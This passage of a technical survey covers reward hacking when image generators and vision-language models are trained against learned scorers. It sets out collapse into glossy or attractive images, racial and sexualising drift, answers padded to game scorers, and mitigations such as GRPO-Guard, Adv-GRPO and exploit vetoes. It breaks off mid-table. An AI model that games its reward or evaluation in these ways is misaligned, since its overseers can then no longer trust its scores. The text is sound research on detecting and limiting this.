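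Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity in a full-size generator, FLUX.1-dev, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark tests whether the generator can still vary its images on request, using 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts or photographic tones. Being unable to do this is a more serious failure than producing similar images for one vague prompt.

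| Training method and reward | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO, HPS | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
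| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPS alone reduced the generator's style coverage by three quarters and its GenEval score by about 15 points. The generator produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and did not follow requests for black-and-white or dimly lit pictures. Adding CLIP as a second reward preserved more variety, but the HPS score also rose less in those runs, so weaker optimisation against HPS may account for part of the difference.

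A scorer that rates glossy images higher under every prompt pushes a generator's styles towards the same look. Chen and colleagues show an oily, heavily rendered image that HPS-v2.1 scores highly for a prompt asking for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of such a glossy image lowers its score.

### Attractive faces

Preference scorers also give higher scores to images of certain kinds of people. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was larger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

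To test the scorers, they edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. "Attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and a fourth preference scorer, MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was weaker (0.30). It wasn't among the top five attributes for plain CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, which suggests that the bias comes from preference training. However, it is difficult to edit one attribute in isolation, and an edit towards "attractive" may also change age or make-up. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness.

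The correlation between score and attractiveness is weaker in ordinary use. For faces from five generators, with matching prompts, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the generator and scorer. Selecting images by score can still visibly raise attractiveness. If score and attractiveness follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.25, the highest-scoring of 100 images will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it raises average attractiveness by $0.25 \times 2.5$, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

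Stronger optimisation can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise along the scorer's gradient without changing the generator's weights. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 steps of optimising for HPSv2.1 raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's images from 0.15 to 0.87, as predicted by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images no longer showed what the prompt asked for. Retraining generators on HPSv2.1 or PickScore also made the faces more attractive, noticeably younger and more often female.

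The same bias could affect leaderboards. In a simulation based on the participants' rankings, attractive AI-generated faces led less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive group, they led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller in that comparison, so the simulation doesn't fully separate the effects of attractiveness and image source.

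### Gender, race and skin tone

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used ReNO to look for changes that the prompt didn't request (*Bias at the End of the Score*, 2026). With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

They also started from images of people of different races, with prompts that named only an occupation. Optimising for HPS changed 89% of the images of non-White people so that a classifier labelled them White. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, while images of White people nearly always kept their label. The starting images were unusual, because the researchers had to search for noise that produced a non-White person from a neutral prompt. Some of the drift might therefore be a return to the generator's default. But when they optimised for a lower score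 instead, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, which points to the scorers as a cause.

Scores on existing images fit this explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the images of White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking can't simply reflect a favourable association. VQAScore ranked White people higher than Black people for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compares HPSv2 and PickScore with the CLIP model they both started from, which can distinguish bias added by preference training from bias already in CLIP.

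Audits that use only generated faces can mislead. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested reward models by lightening and darkening the skin in existing images. On generated faces, the LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin, and picking the best of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a standard scale of lightness. On 210 real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. HPSv2's effect reversed, from 14.3 degrees darker on generated faces to 4.3 degrees lighter on real ones. On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore mainly penalised any change from the original image.

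Xu points out that this doesn't refute the results on race, because changing skin lightness doesn't change the other features that people associate with race. Effects on generated faces also matter to developers, because a scorer used in training rates only generated images. A preference that disappears on real photographs can therefore still change what the generator produces.

### Whether reward gradients make hacking worse

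Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they use the scorer's gradient directly. This is plausible because the gradient can point to changes that the generator would rarely produce by chance. Clark and colleagues' cat-textured mice and AlignProp's collapse within two epochs are consistent with the hypothesis.

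But policy gradients also lead to severe hacking, including all the losses of variety described above for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO, which uses the scorer's gradient, kept more variety than either. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious hacking with ReFL but clear hacking with reinforcement learning.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because the amount of optimisation differed. SRPO's HPS score ended below that of the untrained generator, so that run hardly tested what happens when the score rises. The ReFL run lasted 150 steps, while the reinforcement learning run had reached step 780 when the failures appeared. Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps can mislead in the other direction. Clark and colleagues' gradient method learned much faster than DDPO, so it would have optimised the reward much further in the same number of steps. The current evidence supports the claim that gradients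 lead to hacking sooner, but not that they do more damage for the same gain in score.

A fair test would use both kinds of method to train the same generator against the same scorer, saving many checkpoints. It would then compare checkpoints with equal reward, using blind human ratings of quality and prompt adherence. If gradient methods rely more on fine pixel patterns, slight resizing or recompression should also lower their images' scores more.

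*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses part of this design. It compares DDPO with DRaFT and ReFL, includes versions of DDPO and DRaFT with a KL penalty, and measures diversity by the average distance between images. However, it uses HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore to detect a loss of meaning. All three were trained on human preferences, so a generator could score well on them with the same glossy images and attractive faces that the test is meant to detect.

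## Measures against reward hacking and what they achieve

Developers can limit reward hacking by restricting how the generator changes, making the scorer harder to exploit, or combining several rewards. Testing these measures requires evaluating the generator with something other than the training reward. Many studies use a second preference scorer, but it may share the training reward's biases, so blind comparisons by people are stronger evidence.

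### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty slows real progress because it discourages good changes to the generator as well as bad ones. Training with the penalty took longer in the Flow-GRPO experiments. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports the same slowdown on a text-rendering task, where a penalty weight of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO's reward rise much more slowly. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would therefore end up with a lower reward.

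GARDO, the method by He, Ye and colleagues, makes the penalty more selective. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), it adds a penalty for images whose scores are uncertain, lets the reference model slowly follow the generator, and rewards variety within a batch. The moving reference lets the generator keep improving, but a slow drift in a bad direction is never heavily penalized. The uncertainty test can't catch exploits whose scores have low uncertainty.

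Early stopping requires no extra computation, but the developer needs a measure of quality other than the training reward to know when to stop. It also helps only if quality rises before it falls. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, an AI judge preferred the original generator to every checkpoint they tested, from epoch 30 to epoch 150. The best checkpoint won 46.1% of comparisons.

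### Repairing GRPO's clipping

GRPO's clipping is also meant to limit how much each update raises the probability of the steps that produced a good image. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that this limit fails in flow models. In the Flow-GRPO run they examined, no probability ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, so the limit never took effect.

The cause lies in the formula for the ratio. Let $d$ be the change in the network's predicted next image since it generated the sample, $s$ the standard deviation of the sampler's noise at that step, and $\epsilon$ the standard Gaussian noise it drew. Then

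$$\log \rho = \frac{d \cdot \epsilon}{s} - \frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first term averages zero and the second is always negative, so most ratios fall below 1. For example, if the length of $d$ is twice $s$, about 16% of ratios exceed 1. The spread of the ratios also depends on $s$, so a single limit is too loose for noisy steps and too tight for steps with little noise.

GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and the dependence on $s$:

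$$\log \hat\rho = s\left(\log\rho + \frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2}\right) = d \cdot \epsilon .$$

It also reweights the steps, which reduces the variation in gradient magnitude between them from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

The table compares training that uses ordinary clipping with training that uses GRPO-Guard. The quality index averages the scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and equals 1 for the untrained generator.

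| Generator and training reward | Trained score, ordinary | Trained score, GRPO-Guard | Quality index, ordinary | Quality index, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
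| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached about the same training reward with less loss of quality, although the loss is still clear in the first row. People who compared 100 pairs of images on the GenEval and text tasks also favoured GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall.

The runs in the table used no KL penalty, which makes ordinary clipping look worse than it would in a typical Flow-GRPO run. When both methods used the penalty, in the supplement's comparison, GRPO-Guard still did better. GRPO-Guard also used a third of the baseline's learning rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so smaller updates may explain part of the difference.

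A quality index made of other scorers isn't enough to detect reward hacking. In the PickScore row, the index rose by 16% with ordinary clipping, yet the generator drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and distorted people's proportions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking caused by the scorer's own flaws. Clipping limits the size of each update but not its direction, so many small updates can still lead to the same exploit.

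### Smoothing the scorer's gradient

Methods that train on the scorer's gradient can use a different safeguard. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image cause a large change in a network's output. They replace an image's score with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood, which they approximate with one step against the gradient:

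$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha} r(x+\delta, c) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|},\, c\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. When $\alpha$ is small, the smoothed score is about $r - \alpha\|\nabla_x r\|$. Suppose one image scores 0.30 with a gradient of length 5, and another scores 0.28 with a gradient of length 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, their smoothed scores are 0.25 and 0.27, so the second image now ranks higher. Kim and Sim make a similar small shift in the generator's weights before computing each update. The method leaves the scorer's weights unchanged but needs extra gradient computations.

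In a test of the idea, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained against HPSv2. Over training, sharpness, measured as the drop from the ordinary score to the smoothed one, had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

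The training results are more persuasive. With AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, smoothing raised the final HPSv2.1 score from 24.9 to 32.0, PickScore from 20.2 to 21.5 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. The training reward also rose, so smoothing did more than weaken the optimisation. The gains were much smaller for newer generators. With ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3, for example, ImageReward rose from 1.151 to 1.168.

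Nearly all of this evidence comes from reward models. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images but say the study is too small for firm conclusions. Smoothing should help most against fragile pixel patterns. It is unlikely to remove a preference for saturated colours or attractive faces, because images with those features would keep their high scores after a tiny change to the pixels.

### Retraining the scorer during the run

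TextNorm, Pref-GRPO's win rates and ArtifactReward all change the reward, but the underlying scorer stays fixed while the generator learns. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the scorer as well. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with eight reference images per prompt from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. It then trains Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO and compares the average score of its images with that of the references. If the generated images score higher, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the scorer $R$ with the loss

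$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\log R(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log(1-R(x))\big].$$

If the scorer gives a reference image 0.6 and a generated one 0.8, the loss terms are 0.51 for the reference image and 1.61 for the generated one. Most of the loss comes from the overrated generated image, so retraining mainly lowers its score. For PickScore, Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of the image encoder.

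A rule such as a text-recognition score can't be retrained, so the method adds a second reward for similarity to the reference images. A third variant uses a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, as the scorer. The classifier learns to tell reference images from generated ones using both the whole image and random patches.

On aesthetics, human raters preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO in 85.3% of comparisons after training for text accuracy, and they preferred the DINOv2 version to the untrained generator in 72.4%. With PickScore as the reward, they preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO in 70.0% of comparisons, though this figure is for image quality in the abstract and for aesthetics in the introduction.

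The retrained scorer rewards whatever separates the reference images, which come from Qwen-Image, from Stable Diffusion 3's output. This includes style, so part of the improvement comes from imitating a better model. A developer whose generator is already the best available would need another source of references. The DINOv2 classifier also never receives the prompt, so it can't directly reward a correct count or colour.

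### The generator's own confidence as a reward

*Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) takes its reward from the generator itself instead of an external scorer. Its method, SOLACE, adds known noise to a finished image and measures how well the generator can recover that noise, given the prompt. It repeats this with eight noise samples at several noise levels. If $e_t$ is the average squared error at level $t$, the reward is the average of $-\log e_t$ over the levels. Halving the error at a level from 0.20 to 0.10 raises $-\log e_t$ from 1.61 to 2.30. Kim and Cho reason that a pretrained generator should be better at denoising images that look real and fit their prompt.

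On its own, SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Preference scores hardly changed. Forty people gave about 3,600 responses and tended to prefer the trained generator for both appeal and prompt adherence.

Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to a generator that had already trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
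|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.61 | 22.34 | 0.84 |
| After Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.26 |
| After SOLACE as well | 0.77 | 0.70 | 22.73 | 1.07 |

The SOLACE paper describes the loss on the original reward as mild, but SOLACE undid about two thirds of the PickScore gain. Some of its effect may therefore be a return towards the untrained generator, but not all of it, because the final GenEval score is well above the untrained generator's.

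A generator can also exploit a reward based on its own confidence. Noise is easiest to recover from a blank image, so in some runs the generator began producing blank or textureless images. Kim and Cho avoided this by training on only the last 60% of denoising steps. They also had to generate the training images with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Even when stable, the reward can't target a particular goal, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that it is only weakly related to human preference.

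### Separate targets for each prompt

When developers add several rewards together, a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. Ba and colleagues instead generate 50 images for each prompt, score them with several reward models and use the Pareto front as that prompt's targets. The Pareto front contains every image that no other image matches or beats on all the rewards.

Suppose two rewards give three images the scores (0.90, 0.60), (0.70, 0.80) and (0.65, 0.60). The first two form the front, because each is better than the other on one reward. The third is worse than the second on both. Training pulls the scores of such images towards the front. Optimal transport assigns each image a target by matching the two sets of points so that the total squared distance between matched points is as small as possible. The gradient then flows back through the scorers into the generator.

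Squared distance has a practical advantage over a plain sum of rewards, because the training signal weakens as an image's scores approach their targets. In this first stage, the targets are scores the original generator has already reached, so training puts little pressure on an image to go far beyond them.

The method also removes scorers. At regular intervals, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse, such as those Ba and colleagues had collected for each reward. If it finds them, the program drops the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. The procedure started with CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP and kept only ICT and HP. Training then continued with new targets from the current batch, so the original limit no longer applied.

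Ba and colleagues measured how often the trained generator's image beat the untrained generator's image on several rewards at once. With the full method, 48.0% of images scored higher on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% after training on HP alone. For all four rewards, the figures were only 17.1% and 13.7%.

Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the method to the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of comparisons, to training on a weighted sum of the four rewards in 79.6%, and to training on HP alone in 61.3%. HP does not take the prompt as input, so much of what people liked may have been general appeal.

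The choice of scorers needs an independent check. Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP "strong" because of their accuracy on test data, but that data includes the team's own earlier dataset, which has automatic labels for images from expanded prompts.

### Rewards as an input during pretraining

The methods so far train the generator to increase a reward. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the generator reward scores as an input, along with the caption. Seven reward models score each of the 16 million training images. Training uses the ordinary flow-matching loss, so the generator also learns what low-scoring images look like.

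At generation time, the user requests a high value for each reward. The sampler combines a prediction for high ratings $s^+$ with one for low ratings $s^-$:

$$\hat v = (1+\omega)\,v_\theta(x_t,c,s^+) - \omega\,v_\theta(x_t,c,s^-).$$

If the two predictions for one value are 1.0 and 0.6 and $\omega$ is 2, the result is 1.8. The sampler moves further in the direction that separates high-scoring images from low-scoring ones.

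Training on one reward this way can still distort the generator. A version trained only on the aesthetic score scored 33 out of 100 on GenEval, compared with 52 for a generator trained without rewards. MIRO, trained on all seven rewards, scored 57 and also did better on appeal. But several versions trained on a single reward, including CLIP and VQAScore, also scored 57, so combining rewards wasn't necessary for that gain.

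MIRO lets a user change the balance between rewards without retraining. With a half-synthetic set of captions, it scored 68 on GenEval when the user requested the maximum for every reward. Lowering only the aesthetic request to 0.625 raised the GenEval score to 75 and reduced the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24.

Dufour and colleagues overstate their case when they say that training on several rewards naturally prevents reward hacking. They show that the sampling formula multiplies an image's probability by $(p^+/p^-)^\omega$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the image has the high and the low ratings. With $\omega = 2$, a ratio of 10 multiplies the image's probability by 100. If all seven scorers overrate an image, strong guidance will favour it, much as reinforcement learning would. The main comparisons also evaluate images only with GenEval's detector and reward models.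 A developer with an existing generator can add the ratings by fine-tuning, but this worked slightly less well than training from scratch.

### The Arena study

Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for the voting site Arena, combined several of these ideas and tested the result with votes from Arena's users. They trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT in two separate runs. The first used a preference scorer and two checklists. The second added detectors for exploits they found after the first. They then averaged the two trained generators.

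#### The preference scorer and the checklists

The preference scorer uses Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM, with one added output layer. Ban and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators. They slightly altered the colours of the training images and added faint noise so that the scorer would rely less on fine pixel patterns.

Even with this much data, a generator trained on the scorer alone left out more and more of what the prompts requested while the reward kept rising.

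The faithfulness checklist tests whether an image contains what the prompt requested. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 182,000 yes/no questions for 10,000 prompts, an average of 18 each, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. Combining this checklist with the preference scorer restored missing content but led the generator to add objects that made the answers more obvious. One prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

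A constraint checklist discourages such additions. It checks, for example, whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects the prompt didn't request. Every question is phrased so that "yes" means the image complies, which avoids the usual problem of checklists rewarding objects the prompt excluded.

This checklist applies only to strict prompts, where the user wants nothing extra in the image. A request for a logo with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 3,140 of the prompts as strict, and only these use the constraint reward. On 400 other prompts, its labels matched those of two of the researchers 89.5% of the time. Applying the constraints to every prompt made some backgrounds flat and empty.

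The three rewards have different scales, so the program normalises each one by subtracting its average over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds them with equal weights.

#### The veto

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best generator from the first run and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses only the generated image, while the style detector compares that image with the untrained generator's image for the same prompt.

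A detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward. Let $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{constr}}$ be the normalised rewards, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector that is relevant to the prompt finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. For a strict prompt, the total is

$$R = \big[z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)\big] + z_{\text{faith}} + z_{\text{constr}} .$$

For other prompts, the program leaves out $z_{\text{constr}}$.

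Suppose a strict prompt asks for a storybook illustration and the generator produces a polished photograph. Its preference reward is 1.5, its faithfulness reward 0.4 and its constraint reward −0.2, for a total of 1.7. The veto sets the preference reward to 0, which lowers the total to 0.2. If the preference reward had been −0.8, the veto would have left it unchanged, and the total would be −0.6.

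DiffusionNFT then turns the total into a weight between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral. If the average total for this prompt is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the batch is 1.5, the weight is 0.61 without the veto and 0.51 with it. So the veto removes the incentive to make such an image but doesn't strongly discourage it.

The alternative is to add the detectors' verdicts as another reward. Ban and colleagues argue that this gives the generator a new target to exploit, because it is then rewarded for avoiding detection. Normalisation may cause a second problem. If 2% of images contain an exploit and the verdicts are normalised in the same way as the other rewards, a clean image gets 0.14 and a flagged one gets −7. This penalty would then outweigh the image's other rewards, even if the flag was a false alarm.

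#### What each part added

The table gives the share of comparisons each trained generator won against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. Two AI models judged every pair in both orders.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| With constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 |
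| With constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| With detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| With detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the strict-constraint and veto generators | 0.660 | 0.572 |

Combining preference with faithfulness produced the largest gain, although the faithfulness checklist did badly alone. Using the detectors as a veto gave an overall win rate of 0.635, clearly better than the 0.526 from the added reward. The same recipe without detectors scored 0.642. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.025 either way, so the veto had no measurable effect on the win rate.

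The strict constraint and the veto changed which images failed. The strict-constraint generator clearly lost on 204 prompts and the veto generator on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. This may be why averaging the two generators' weight changes worked better than averaging two checkpoints from one run (0.660 against 0.644 with Gemini as the judge), though the difference is small.

More votes made the scorer a better training signal. Ban and colleagues used the first-run recipe and obtained win rates of 0.537 with about 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The freely available PickScore also worked fairly well, with a win rate of 0.626 for the averaged generator.

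The checklists account for part of the compute. A run generates 172,800 images, and at 18 questions per image the VLM may have to answer about three million faithfulness questions.

#### What human voters preferred

FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points in blind votes on Arena, with a combined margin of error of about 19. This implies a win rate of about 60%, which is between the two AI judges' estimates.

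The first run produced all but 12 of those points. The remaining 12 are within the margin of error, so human votes confirm that combining preference with checklists helps, but not that the veto and averaging help further.

Ban and colleagues applied the first-run recipe to a second generator, Ideogram 4, and had to add a reward for correct text because training damaged its lettering. Training with the preference reward alone gave a win rate of 0.266, compared with 0.553 for the full recipe. On Arena, the rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, a smaller gain with a combined margin of error of about 14 points.

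These results cover two generators and one random seed for each recipe. Gemini chose the best checkpoint of each run on the same 1,000 prompts used for the reported win rates, so those rates are somewhat optimistic. The averaged FLUX.2-dev generator had a win rate of 66.0% on those prompts and 60.1% on 791 prompts from another benchmark. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so the Gemini judge may favour generators trained on them. Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand.

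The human test is independent of the AI judges, but its votes come from Arena, which also supplied the prompts and the scorer's training data. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the recipe satisfies Arena's users than of how the generator would perform elsewhere.

The detectors cover only exploits that the researchers had already seen. If further training produced a third kind of exploit, the preference scorer would keep rewarding it until someone noticed and wrote another detector.

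## Training models that write about images

When the policy writes text about a given image, the scorer has to check whether the text is true of the image. For the earlier picture of a white cat on a black chair, the caption "a black cat resting on an elegant white chair" is fluent and plausible, and only a comparison with the image reveals that it is wrong.

Models that write about images generate text one token at a time, so developers can apply reinforcement learning directly to the token probabilities, as they do with generators that produce image tokens.

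### ESPER: CLIP similarity as the reward

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, taught a text-only language model, GPT-2, to describe pictures without any image-caption pairs. In their system, ESPER, CLIP turns the picture into a vector, and a small network converts this into ten vectors that GPT-2 processes like the first words of a text. GPT-2 continues the text, and CLIP compares the result with the picture. With $u_x$ as CLIP's vector for picture $x$ and $v_y$ as its vector for text $y$, the reward is

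$$r(x,y) = 50\cos(u_x, v_y) - 10 .$$

A cosine of 0.20 gives a reward of 0, and a cosine of 0.30 gives 5. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and changes only the small network. PPO limits each update much as GRPO does, but it estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average.

CLIP similarity doesn't require good prose, so a jumble of relevant words could score well. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the text-only GPT-2 and a reward for text that has high probability under a language model. Language models give repeated phrases too high a probability, so this reward needed a repetition penalty.

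On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, ESPER scored 78.2 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. The best earlier method without paired captions scored 63.6. ESPER reached 78.2 only when GPT-2 was first trained on caption text without the images. It scored 29.1 without that step, so the result depends heavily on writing in the style of a caption.

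ESPER's facts were less reliable than its style. For one photograph, it wrote that the weather was clear when prompted for a caption, but described walking in the rain when prompted for a blog post. It also miscounted people, which fits CLIP's weakness at counting.

### Fact-RLHF: giving the scorer captions

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained a scorer on human preferences instead. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from LLaVA, an early VLM, and chose the answer from each pair with fewer hallucinations (claims the image doesn't support). If neither answer had any, they chose the more helpful one. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

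The scorer started from the same kind of fine-tuned VLM as the policy and sometimes failed to detect details the policy had made up. Fact-RLHF therefore gives the scorer extra text, both in training and when it scores answers. For COCO photographs, this text is five human captions, and for some other questions it is a written explanation of the right answer. If the policy describes a black cat and the captions mention a white one, the scorer can find the contradiction by comparing the texts. The captions don't help when the policy makes up a detail they don't cover, such as a collar.

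Fact-RLHF also penalizes answer length and wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate general answer quality, MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
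| With ordinary preference scorer | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| With Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Training on the ordinary scorer raised GPT-4's general ratings of the model by seven points but did not improve its hallucination score. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to exploit the scorer with longer answers. Fact-RLHF did better on both measures, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties, and a gain of 0.3 on 96 questions is weak evidence. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

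### Scoring the text without using the picture

A preference pair for this task has one image, one question and two answers. A scorer can fit many of these pairs without using the image, much as a scorer for generated images can fit many pairs by rewarding appeal. It might favour long answers, a careful tone or plausible statements such as "the banana is yellow".

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) measured how much scorers rely on such shortcuts. Li, Wen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B, a VLM, as a scorer on three preference datasets and removed the images at different stages. The table gives percentage accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset.

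| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images made little difference. But the ordinary scorers' average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when Li and colleagues tested them on the datasets they hadn't been trained on.

Length explains part of this. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length rule learned from one dataset fails on the other. Yet text-only scorers remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. POVID's wrong answers are correct answers with false details inserted, so a scorer can learn to penalise any description, true or false, that the question didn't ask for.

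Li and colleagues tested whether the ordinary scorers depended on the same cues by splitting each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only scorer got right and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary scorers were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. A gap this large suggests that they rely heavily on text, though some of those pairs may be harder.

#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

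Their remedy trains a text-only scorer alongside the main one. If the two have losses $\mathcal{L}_t$ and $\mathcal{L}$ on a pair, the main scorer's loss on that pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t} .$$

Suppose the main loss is 0.5. If the text-only loss is 0.1, the answer is nearly predictable from the text alone, and the weight is 0.17. If the text-only loss is 2.0, the weight is 0.80. Developers discard the text-only scorer after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

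Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The scorers also became better at choosing among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, as rated by GPT-4o:

| Scorer's training data | MM-Vet, ordinary | MM-Vet, reweighted | LLaVA-Bench, ordinary | LLaVA-Bench, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | – | 73.3 | – |
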